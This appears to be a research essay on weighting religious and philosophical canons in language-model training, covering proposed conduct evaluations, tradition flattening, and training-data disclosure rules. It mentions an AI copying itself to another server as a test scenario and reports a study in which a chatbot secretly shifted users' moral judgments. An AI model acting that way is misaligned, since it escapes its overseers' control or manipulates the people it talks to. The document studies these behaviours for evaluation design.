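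The canon is more likely to affect answers to questions that the alignment training examples don't cover, and there may be many of those. Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This leaves more room for pretraining to matter, but lessons from a canon might be just as narrow.

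### Why documents about AI may work better than documents about people

When a prompt tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model has to estimate

P(action | the one acting is an AI assistant, situation)

Documents about AI conduct directly change the language model's predictions of what an AI assistant will do. Documents about a truthful king change its predictions of what a truthful king will do, which affects the assistant only if the model treats the two as similar. Under the persona selection model, post-training would have to select a character who resembles the king for those documents to have an effect.

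Several results fit this explanation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh made two sets of 5,400 documents, one claiming that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems develop empathy for other beings, and one recommending attention to welfare without mentioning AI. The model trained on the first set was noticeably more compassionate. Tice and colleagues found that stories about a virtuous being named by a special symbol helped when the prompt told the model it was that being. In the reflection experiments from the previous section, first-person comments changed the assistant, while third-person comments had almost no effect.

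These results are not conclusive. The two sets of animal documents differed in more than the mention of AI: the AI version referred to empathy for non-human beings, while the other template referred only to "welfare considerations". The documents about good AI may have worked because they resembled the test or because they had no padding. Kutasov and colleagues' result is partly evidence for the opposite conclusion, since practice in advising humans improved the model's own conduct. But the model was speaking as the assistant, so the advice was already linked to its identity. No experiment here tested plain documents about human virtue at the same scale as the documents about AI.

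An experiment that changed only the actor could refute the explanation. A developer would rewrite the documents about good AI, keeping their length, so that a human faces the same temptation, gives the same reasons and makes the same choice. An AI that resists copying itself to another server would become an official who refuses to stay on after her term. If the human versions reduced an AI's bad choices on unfamiliar questions by as much as the originals, the identity of the actor would not matter. The rewritten novels would then have failed because they were padded or too unlike the test. That would strengthen the case for canonical texts, or at least for short, pointed ones such as parables and the exchanges in the *Mencius*.

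### A test for a canon

The following design would take far less compute than pretraining a new model for each comparison. All the models start from the same base model of about 7 billion parameters and go through 100 billion tokens of midtraining. In four of the five groups, 2% of those tokens, or 2 billion, come from a collection of 500 million tokens that the model trains on four times.

| Group | Special collection | Reason for including it |
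|---|---|---|
| Canon | Canonical works with their commentaries | The proposal itself |
| Ordinary prose | Histories, travel books, letters and novels of similar age, in translation where the canon is | Separates the canon from old books in general |
| AI conduct | Documents in which an AI chooses well | Checks that the test can detect a change |
| Human conduct | The same documents with human actors | Tests whether the actor's identity matters |
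| No addition | None; the usual mixture fills the space | Shows the effect of adding anything |

The developer should train each group three times, each time with the data in a different random order. If the three canon models differ from one another as much as they differ from the ordinary-prose models, the canon has had no detectable effect. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for each full run. At the same rate, all fifteen midtraining runs would take about 55,000 hours, less than three of their full runs.

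Knowledge, reasoning and conduct need separate scores, because a single average could rise on knowledge alone.

- **Knowledge.** The model identifies passages, completes them and states which school holds which view. Half the questions should concern obscure works, since any model will know the famous lines.
- **Reasoning.** The model applies a named tradition to a new case, for example what a Confucian, a Stoic and a Shafi'i jurist would each say about a son who wants to sell his late father's unprofitable shop. Scholars of each tradition grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
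- **Conduct.** The model does a job with real tools in a simulated office. While keeping a charity's accounts, it might find that it could cover this month's wages by quietly using a gift that the donor reserved for a well. The score depends on what it does with the money. In a separate conversation, the model also judges someone else who faces the same choice, as in Reblitz-Richardson's study.

No prompt in the conduct test should mention religion, philosophy or ethics, and no scenario should resemble a document in the training data. Before training starts, scholars should write down which choices they expect the canon to make more common. Otherwise, the developer could find a canonical text to support almost any change and count it as an improvement.

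The conduct test also has to be much larger than the sets of 26 and 30 questions about animals. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a fall in bad choices from 20% to 15%, the usual approximation is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average rate, 0.175, and *d* is the difference, 0.05. This gives about 920 independent scenarios for each group. Rewording one scenario 30 times does not make it 30 scenarios.

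The developer then gives every model the same post-training and repeats all the tests. At least two recipes are necessary, one based on general helpful answers and one on code, and each should include reinforcement learning. The share of the effect that survives is

survival = (ordinary prose − canon, after post-training) / (ordinary prose − canon, before)

with each term a rate of bad choices. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, with the ordinary model in place of the prose group and a prompt saying only that the model is an AI, the difference went from 35.5 points to 28.6, so about 80% survived. The lead of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents over question-and-answer training fell to about 1% of its original size.

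If the canon models beat the ordinary-prose models on knowledge but not on conduct, the developer can still defend the canon on grounds of accuracy, but should stop claiming that it improves the assistant's character. If the canon and ordinary-prose models improve equally on conduct, the cause is something old books share, such as long, careful argument, and the developer could get the same benefit without choosing a canon. If only the AI-conduct group improves, the money would be better spent on documents of that kind. If neither the canon group nor the AI-conduct group improves, the result means little, because the test was probably too weak to detect a change. If the canon does improve conduct, the developer still has to check how the same training affected the model's treatment of traditions outside the canon.

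## Checking for entrenchment and flattening of traditions

A canon that improves a model's knowledge or conduct may still make the model worse for people outside that canon. It could cause entrenchment, in which one tradition's views become the model's default and grow harder to change. It could also cause flattening, in which the model blends traditions into a general outlook and loses what distinguishes them. Nobody seems to have measured either in a model with an upweighted canon, so the evidence comes from comparisons between languages, models trained only on old text, and studies of how chatbots affect their users.

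### Shares that add up to one

The shares in a mixture add up to 1, so giving one tradition more weight means giving something else less. If the tradition's share rises from *p* to *q* and the developer shrinks everything else in proportion, every other share is multiplied by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*).

In a 6-trillion-token pretraining run, even twenty passes over a canon of 500 million tokens reduce every other source's tokens by only about 0.17%. The reduction is much larger when canonical works share a fixed number of tokens. If a developer divides a billion tokens equally among five religions and then doubles Christianity's 200 million, each of the other four drops to 150 million.

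A developer might also take the space from other material on religion, because religion already has enough. At the 1.8% share that Olmix computed, web pages on religion would hold 108 billion tokens. Taking the canon's 10 billion from these pages would remove 9% of them. That would hardly affect what a model knows about Catholicism, since thousands of pages describe it, but a rite that only one page describes would have a 9% chance of disappearing from the training data.

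### One tradition's terms as the default

A model can reproduce many facts about every tradition and still describe them all in the terms of one. If someone asks what Jews believe about salvation, a model trained on a heavily Christian corpus might construct a Jewish doctrine of how souls are saved, even though many rabbis would say the question itself is a Christian one.

Johnson and colleagues described an early case in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022). They gave GPT-3 texts from several countries and found that its output sometimes replaced the values in a text with ones more common in the United States. They chose the texts to provoke conflicts between values, and the model dates from 2020, so the study is weak evidence of how often this happens now.

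The latest version of *One Model, Many Morals* has newer and broader evidence, from tests of 13 models in six languages. Native speakers of each language had judged some of the dilemmas used. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those judgments, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. In explaining its answers, the best-performing model appealed most often to duty in Hindi and to consequences in the other five languages. Appeals to divine command made up no more than 3% of its reasoning in any language, including Arabic.

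Another language model classified these explanations, and one expert checked only 40 of them, all in English or Hindi. The low figure for divine command also needs to be compared with what Arabic speakers would write about the same dilemmas. Still, the models' default seems to be secular and focused on outcomes. Giving a canon extra weight might weaken that default or replace it with another.

The source of such a default is hard to find. Only about 3% of the wording in the traced answers matched training data, so the models had apparently generalised from many pages. A developer could not fix the problem by deleting a few pages.

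In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) looked for a corpus's assumptions inside a model trained on it. They trained a small model only on 37 nineteenth-century novels by ten women, then used sparse autoencoders to separate its internal activity into individual features. Features for gender and kinship were the most stable, and themes became more entangled in the model's later layers. They chose the eleven themes in advance. A developer could use the same method to compare models trained with and without the canon, for example to see whether features for Christian sin become active in passages about karma.

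### Carozza's objection to blending

Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought and sits on Meta's Oversight Board, told Fauria that a living tradition can absorb ideas from outside and grow. He thinks AI often "throws it all together, mixes it all up" instead. The result could be a middle ground between traditions, or it could favour Western religions.

Pretraining on many traditions does not by itself produce a blend. For an ideal base model, the probability of an answer is

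P(answer | question) = Σ P(*t* | question) × P(answer | *t*, question)

where the sum runs over the traditions *t*. If a question names the Shafi'i school, nearly all the weight falls on one tradition. "How should I mourn my father?" leaves the tradition open, but the model would still usually produce a Jewish answer or a Buddhist one, because few real pages mix the two. Upweighting changes how often each kind of answer appears.

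Blending is more likely to begin in post-training, when developers reward answers that suit every user, or when a language model writes the commentary on a canon. Carozza's worry applies more to these steps than to how sources are weighted. The exception is a tradition with so little text that the model never learns its answers properly and fills the gaps from a larger, related tradition. A Jain who asks about fasting might be given Hindu or Buddhist practices labelled as Jain. Giving Jain texts more weight would reduce this flattening.

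A developer can test for flattening by asking the model questions on which traditions disagree. The model answers each question once for every tradition, an editor removes names and technical terms, and scholars guess which answer belongs to which tradition. With five traditions, random guesses would be right about 20% of the time. If the scholars place 80% of the old model's answers correctly and 60% of the new one's, the traditions have become harder to tell apart. The scholars should also mark factual errors, because they can easily place an answer that caricatures its tradition.

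### Old morals in old texts

An old book contains the ordinary opinions of its author, translator and editor, as well as any scriptural commands. Several groups have trained models only on text from before a cut-off year, which gives some idea of how such opinions affect a model when its training data includes no modern text.

The best test uses Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete twelve sentences with a judgment and a reason, on subjects including contraception, the death penalty and women in high office. The models gave opposite judgments on ten of the twelve. In Talkie's answers, interracial marriage was "unsuccessful" and hitting a misbehaving child was "justifiable".

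The researchers deliberately selected contested subjects, so ten out of twelve is not a general rate of disagreement. They also made GPT-5.5 take a side, after it had avoided doing so in 94 of 300 trial answers. Talkie is also not a reliable guide to what people thought in 1930. Eight of the questions came from old Gallup polls, all taken after Talkie's cut-off, and its side matched the earliest available poll result on five of them. The two models also differ in size and post-training. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* release includes a modern model with the same architecture and training compute as Talkie, which would allow a fairer comparison.

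*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measures how often a language model produces prejudiced text without being asked to. Kocur trained models on 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918, then gave the largest one 2,577 neutral openings from period documents. 320 of its continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, which would put the rate for all continuations at roughly 1%, with a wide margin of error. Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller model produced a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

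Kocur also had five current language models judge a slightly earlier set of flagged passages. The share they judged prejudiced ranged from 6% to 40%, although all five used written criteria. A developer who wants to know whether a canon has made a model more prejudiced will need people to read many more than 32 of its answers.

There is less evidence on the other historical models. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946. Its developers, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, write in *History LLMs* that such models reproduce the "normative judgments" of their period more reliably, but they give no figures. They also report a colleague's warning that models trained on surviving archives may reproduce colonial hierarchies. *A Language Model from 1913* warns that its model may produce offensive text, but does not test the model's values. It adds that modern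 values could have leaked into the training data and would be hard to detect.

A canon that makes up well under 1% of a modern mixture influences a model much less than it would as the entire corpus. Modern text also has a lasting influence. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned a modern model on period prose, and readers could still tell its output from real period writing. That result is about historical voice, but it suggests that a few hundred old books won't give a model the morals of 1900.

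Adding whole libraries is riskier. One pass over the English volumes in Harvard's collection of old books would take up 1.8% of a 6-trillion-token run, over 200 times as much as one pass over the canon. A developer who wants Augustine should add his works without the Victorian travel writing in the same collection.

### Influence on users and later training data

A model's default matters more if it spreads. People may adopt views from a chatbot and express them in their writing, which may then become training data for the next model.

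Chatbots can change people's moral judgments when instructed to. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to move their ratings, and four with a neutral one. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed.

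The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken right after the talks. After people talked with the chatbot, high ratings fell and low ratings rose, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the change. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this alternative explanation.

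In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 participants talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its moral judgments. This is closer to the case of a model with extra scripture in its training data, which would not be trying to persuade anyone. People who talked to Talkie ended up with a lower opinion of the morals of a century ago, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that they had reconsidered their own values. However, the Talkie group knew that the model came from 1930, and an assistant's users would have no such warning about its canon.

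Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that mutual influence between models and users can fix false beliefs in place. In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI adviser try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The adviser learns from each person's opinion with trust λ₁, and each person learns from the adviser with trust λ₂. People treat the adviser's opinion as independent evidence although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence again and again. The group eventually becomes certain of a wrong answer if

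(*N* − 1) λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the adviser to the people and back. With 100 people, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.2, confidence doubles every time and soon outweighs anything new that people observe.

Even a chatbot with millions of users may not cross this threshold, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their model also assumes that there is a true answer and that people never talk to one another. But believers argue with their families and clergy, and they can't use measurement to settle whether divorce is permissible.

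Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process, using a small GPT model to play 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one extreme. Their evidence from real users is mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages across about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations over a year. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Among the heaviest users, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred.

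How far upweighting a tradition raises its share of later corpora depends on whether people's own writing changes too. Suppose 40% of what people write online about religion concerns one tradition, and upweighting makes that tradition's share of each new model's religious writing ten percentage points higher than its share of the religious text the model was trained on. Suppose also that models write 30% of the religious pages in every later corpus. If people go on writing as before, the tradition's share rises to 43% in the next corpus and levels off at about 44%. If people's writing comes to match the latest corpus, the share rises by three points with each new corpus.

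### How far the replies hold

Defenders of upweighting can reply that an unweighted web corpus also entrenches some ways of thinking. The results in six languages support this, since consequences became the usual basis for moral reasoning in Arabic without any developer intending it. But this does not show that upweighting a particular canon would be less harmful, so a developer has to run the same checks on both the weighted and unweighted mixtures.

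Canons also contain their own dissenters, which makes it harder for one answer to become the default but does little to stop one tradition's terms from spreading. Job accuses God of injustice, Ecclesiastes doubts that wisdom is rewarded, and Mencius defends the overthrow of a tyrant. But dissenters inside a canon usually share its questions. Job, for example, never doubts that God exists. Dissenters who went further, such as the Charvakas, Indian materialists who rejected the Vedas and life after death, often survive only in their opponents' quotations.

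Some experimental evidence supports the reply that later training can rebalance the model. In the work on survey answers described in the previous section, a balanced set of example answers reset even extreme preferences. This should work for stated positions on subjects that the examples cover. It is less likely to remove habits of description that nobody thought to address in the examples, and a few thousand examples cannot replace a neglected tradition's books. If the developer releases the base model, other companies will build assistants on it and may skip the rebalancing.

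### Counting traditions in a mixture

A developer can summarise how concentrated a mixture is with the effective number of traditions, the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

It equals the number of traditions when all the shares are equal, and approaches 1 as one tradition takes over.

| Shares of the canonical budget | Effective number |
|---|---|
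| 70%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 2.7 |
| 40% and four of 15% | 4.5 |
| Five of 20% | 5.0 |
| The first mixture, with the 70% relabelled as three equal branches | 5.9 |

The last row has the same texts as the first. If the 70% is Christian, counting Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox works separately more than doubles the result. A developer should therefore fix the list of traditions before computing anything, and use the same list when comparing mixtures.

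Qiu and colleagues object that entropy treats closely related concepts as if they had nothing in common. It would likewise count five Protestant denominations with 20% each as five unrelated traditions. The mathematicians Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold devised a correction for this problem when measuring the diversity of species. It replaces each *p*ᵢ inside the logarithm with Σⱼ *Z*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ, where *Z*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of *i* and *j* from 0 to 1. If three of five equal traditions have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and the other two have a similarity of 0 to every other tradition, the effective number falls from 5.0 to 2.8. The correction requires someone to decide how similar traditions such as Judaism and Christianity are, and their members may disagree.

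Even the corrected number leaves out a lot. It is the same whichever tradition has the 70%, it does not fall when a sixth tradition has no text, and it gives a missionary's account of Yoruba religion the same weight as a diviner's. It also measures only the training data. To measure the model, the developer could collect a thousand answers to open questions such as how to mourn, have readers record which tradition's reasons each answer uses, and apply the same formula to each tradition's share of the answers.

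### Remedies within the mixture

Caps and floors on each tradition's share deal most directly with the loss of space. With five traditions, a cap of 40% and a floor of 15%, if one tradition reaches the cap, the other four must have 15% each, which gives an effective number of 4.5. But percentage floors can force too much repetition. In a billion-token budget, 15% is 150 million tokens, so a tradition with only 10 million tokens would need 15 passes. A better floor guarantees a number of passes, such as four over every tradition's core works, and applies to the data that remains after filtering. Ordinary web pages on religion should have their own floor, so that the canon does not displace what believers write about their lives.

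Pairing a text with its critics can reduce the risk from its outdated morals. For example, the *Laws of Manu* could be paired with *Annihilation of Caste* (1936) by B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a caste that Hindus treated as untouchable and publicly burned a copy of the *Laws*. If the developer puts both texts in one training document, the model learns to predict Ambedkar's argument with the passages he attacks in its context. Whether this works better than including them separately is untested. The pairing has to cover every tradition, including secular ones, because a corpus that included critics of Manu but none of John Stuart Mill would teach the model that only Manu's tradition needs criticism.

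Members of each tradition should write the tests. Outsiders tend to ask about what they find striking, such as caste or polygamy, while a member might ask what to say to a widow on the seventh day of mourning. The writers should include people from rival schools and practitioners who are not scholars. The developer then compares the models with and without the canon on each tradition separately, because the average can rise even when one tradition's score falls sharply. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 360 questions per tradition, by the formula from the previous section. With twenty traditions and the usual 5% threshold, at least one is likely to show a significant change by chance, so the developer should repeat any alarming result with new questions.

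Finally, the weights should expire after two years or at the start of the next pretraining run, whichever comes first. The developer would then return to the old mixture unless the test results justified renewing the new one. The review should repeat the audit on a fresh web corpus, since the canon may by then have more copies and quotations online, some of them generated by the developer's own models. Keeping a sample of text from before chatbots became common would help separate changes in what people write from changes that the models introduced.

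## Who controls the choice of sources now

These checks only help if someone who knows the mixture is willing to change it. For most widely used models, the only people who know the mixture and can change it are a few employees of the company that makes the model, and outsiders cannot inspect their decisions. Owners, governments, churches and publishers mostly influence which texts are available or how a finished model may answer, and seldom decide how many times a model trains on a text.

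### What developers disclose

European law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names one dataset, Common Crawl. It lists the rest only by type, such as reference works, patents, government documents and source code. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, is similar but adds that a portion of the corpus comes from "acquired physical texts", presumably scanned books. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company formerly called xAI, names no text dataset in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), but mentions posts from X, a social network in the same group.

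None of the three companies gives a share for any source or lists religion or philosophy among its kinds of text. The figures are also too coarse for a canon to be visible. Twenty passes over a canon of 500 million tokens would make up at most 0.1% of a corpus this size, so a company could add or remove them without changing its summary.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries from A+ to F in *GPAI Training Transparency*, and the table uses those grades.

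| Model | Text datasets named | Shares | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | Not published | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | Not published | C | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | None | Not published | C | C |
| Apertus | All | Published | A | A+ |

In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL complains that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they used, so an auditor can't search that version for a given commentary.

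Developers may be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found that training data was among the areas they were most secretive about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

Apertus, a model from Swiss public universities, shows that a developer can publish much more. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that they used public datasets and ran no crawler of their own, which makes full publication easier. A company with licensed archives and private user data could not release everything, but it could still publish the share of its training data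 that comes from each source.

The Allen Institute goes further with Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues released the pool of available text, the mix they used, and a sample mix of 150 billion tokens for cheaper experiments. Someone who thinks Olmo 3 neglects Buddhist philosophy can check how much of it the mix contains and train a model on a corrected mix. Training the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model would cost about $2.75 million at market prices for computing, which is too much for most religious communities but affordable for a government or a large university. Publication does not give those communities any say in the original mix, because the institute's staff chose the sources and the tests.

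### Who sets the shares inside a company

Outsiders know very little about who chooses pretraining sources. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Likely Used to Train GPT-5*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited a data team of 35 people with collecting and curating the corpus. Those credits date from 2023, and they don't show who settled disagreements about each source's share of the corpus.

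Olmo 3's developers describe their procedure more fully. For midtraining, researchers tested sources separately, and then the team ran joint tests to choose between candidate mixes. For pretraining, Olmix computed the topic shares from test scores, so a subject such as religion can lose share without anyone deciding that it should. Whoever picks the tests may therefore have the most control over a canon's weight, possibly without ever having thought about canons.

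Seniority probably matters too. Ziems and colleagues point out that the workers who label data for language models seldom choose which values the labels should reflect; project managers or clients do. Staff who prepare pretraining data may likewise carry out goals that executives set.

Outsiders can learn little about pretraining from news about company staffing. Bloomberg News' *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink service took over the team of several hundred experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. Such work is usually part of post-training, and the report does not indicate that the team decides how much of the pretraining data comes from each source.

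xAI has argued in court that such decisions should stay secret. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block it, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, explains that xAI locates its secret in its judgments about which datasets to use and how to use them. That is close to a definition of a mixture. LawAI accepts that xAI probably has valuable secrets of this kind but doubts that a high-level summary would reveal them.

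In March 2026 the court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). xAI appealed. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that supports the law and argues that large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* predicted that the appeal court would issue its opinion later in 2026. Even if California wins, data mixtures may change little. OpenAI already complies by publishing its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which describes its sources in general categories such as public data, partners' data and synthetic data.

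### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Musk has been unusually open about wanting to change what his company's models learn from. On 20 June 2025 he wrote on X that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result, according to Ngo (2025), *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*. He said models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". According to the technology site The Decoder, Grok was supposed to add missing information and delete errors, and Musk called for "divisive facts" as training material.

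Taken literally, this plan would change pretraining far more than upweighting a canon would, because it would replace authors' words with a model's version instead of leaving them intact. The model would also have to decide questions that it has no evidence to settle. The Gospels say that Jesus died on a cross, and the Quran says that his enemies did not crucify him. A model instructed to delete errors would have to change one of the books or leave both alone, and leaving both alone would mean treating some sources as worth keeping whether or not they are accurate.

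The company has visibly done much less. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Fortune (2025) reported Musk's statement that Grok examines a source such as a Wikipedia page and works out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing". Articles adapted from Wikipedia carried a notice saying so. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by early 2026 Grok was both suggesting and approving most of the changes. Later that year, two writers for the legal site Lawfare noticed suggestions that had waited more than six weeks for a decision, and found that the reviews had stopped in April without an announcement.

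There seems to be no public evidence that the company retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. SpaceXAI mentions neither Grokipedia nor any such corpus in its training summary. It does list synthetic text from earlier Grok models, which it uses where data in a subject or language is scarce. That category could include rewritten articles.

The clearest case of interference with Grok's sources affected its answers but not its pretraining data. In February 2025 an employee changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to make it ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorised. Editing a system prompt takes minutes and works at once, whereas changing pretraining means training a new model, so an owner who wants quick results has little reason to change the pretraining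 mixture.

Musk still takes an interest in the choice of sources. Hong's *It will inherit your thoughts* (August 2026) reported that Musk had told SpaceX employees that Grok would train on company data and that they should think of themselves as its parents. An owner personally picked this source, although the announcement alone doesn't establish how much company data Grok will get or at which stage of training. Musk describes Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), so he would presumably call this correction rather than favouritism, but most people who favour a source believe it is right.

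Grokipedia can also affect other companies' models. *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, from heise, describes answers in which ChatGPT drew on the encyclopedia without listing it as a source. That example concerns answers rather than training, but Grokipedia is public, so its articles can also enter other developers' pretraining data unless filters remove them.

### China's rules on training data

Of the large powers, China has the most detailed rules on training data for AI models. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Providers must use lawful sources and work to make their training data accurate, objective and diverse. The services themselves must uphold "core socialist values".

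*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

1. Before collecting text from a source, the developer assesses it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, the developer must not use the source.
2. After collection, the developer checks the text again and applies the same limit.
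3. Before launch, the developer tests the finished model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

The listed harms include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. The first two steps apply directly to pretraining data, and the third applies to output. Because the limit applies to whole sources, it can remove harmless texts along with forbidden ones. For example, an archive of Tibetan Buddhism with many speeches by the Dalai Lama might fail the check, which would also exclude its medieval commentaries. A developer could presumably avoid this by splitting the archive into several sources.

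These rules mainly filter text and set almost no weights. Their closest equivalent to a weight is a requirement to combine foreign text with Chinese text in a reasonable proportion, which they do not specify.

State-backed corpora come closer to upweighting. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which is aligned with the country's internet regulator, released a collection of about 50 billion tokens for training models. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that the collection relied heavily on official documents and state media, and that one file mentioned Xi Jinping 86,314 times. One pass over the collection would make up 0.8% of a 6-trillion-token run, a hundred times the share of one pass over a 500-million-token canon. But developers are free to leave it out, and few disclose whether they use it. The newspaper also described a model that a research institute under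 the regulator had trained partly on Xi's political philosophy. This shows that an official canon can enter a model's training, but the model was for internal use at the time, so it doesn't show that commercial chatbots learned from that canon.

### The American order on "woke" AI

The United States has set requirements for language models through federal purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

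The order concerns what models output and sets no rules about pretraining sources. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures. The order also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where they can. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget instructed agencies to obtain a usage policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

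The order could still affect pretraining indirectly, because companies rarely want to train a separate model for the government. A developer who upweighted Catholic social teaching to improve answers about Catholicism would face little risk, but one who announced that the same texts would shift the model's default views on wages or abortion might have to explain why this wasn't a partisan judgment built into the outputs. Nobody seems to have tested such a case.

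### Models built for a language or a faith

Governments and state-linked companies also fund their own models, and some openly change the pretraining mixture. The clearest example is Jais, an Arabic and English model that a technology group in Abu Dhabi released in 2023 with a local university and the American chip company Cerebras. According to *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sengupta et al., 2023), the developers went through about 72 billion Arabic tokens 1.6 times, so Arabic made up 116 billion of the 395 billion training tokens, or 29%.

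Text in a language may not come from its speakers' own tradition, though. Nearly a quarter of that Arabic text was machine-translated from English Wikipedia and Books3, a collection of pirated books, mostly in English. A model trained on it learns Arabic partly from what English speakers chose to write about. The developers used translations because they couldn't find enough good Arabic text, but a ministry that wants a model to learn its country's own thought should ask for the list of sources as well as the language's share of the training text.

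India's government-funded BharatGen project made a similar decision in pretraining. For its first Param model, which has 2.9 billion parameters, it reserved a quarter of the corpus for Indian-language text. This is far more than the natural share, but it favours Hindi speakers in general rather than any particular scripture or school.

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, launched a chatbot in August 2025 and promoted it as fluent in Arabic and aware of Islamic culture and values. The pretraining data for the underlying model, ALLaM, did include Arabic. One 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English. It is much less clear how much of the Arabic was religious and which schools of law it came from. The Islamic character of the chatbot's answers could come from pretraining, post-training or a few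 lines of instructions.

### Systems built on one church's documents

Magisterium AI answers questions about Catholic teaching. The Catholic technology company Longbeard launched it in 2023, and it is not an official Vatican product. When someone asks whether a godparent must be Catholic, the system searches a library of tens of thousands of church documents, passes the relevant ones to a language model and returns an answer with citations. The library determines which documents the model can be given, but it doesn't change the model's pretraining, which another company carried out on its own mixture of data.

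This arrangement gives a religious community real control at low cost. The operator can add a new papal document the day it is published, remove a bad translation and show users where each answer came from. But the system still depends on the underlying model to interpret the question and weigh the documents, so any secular or Protestant ways of describing things in that model can carry over into the summary. Longbeard has also announced plans for its own Catholic language model, Ephrem. Training it from scratch would let the company choose the training data, while adapting someone else's model would leave most of the original mixture in place.

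A system like this also reaches only people who look for it. A Catholic who asks ChatGPT about godparents gets whatever answer OpenAI's sources and training produce. This is one reason religious leaders have also begun to address the large companies.

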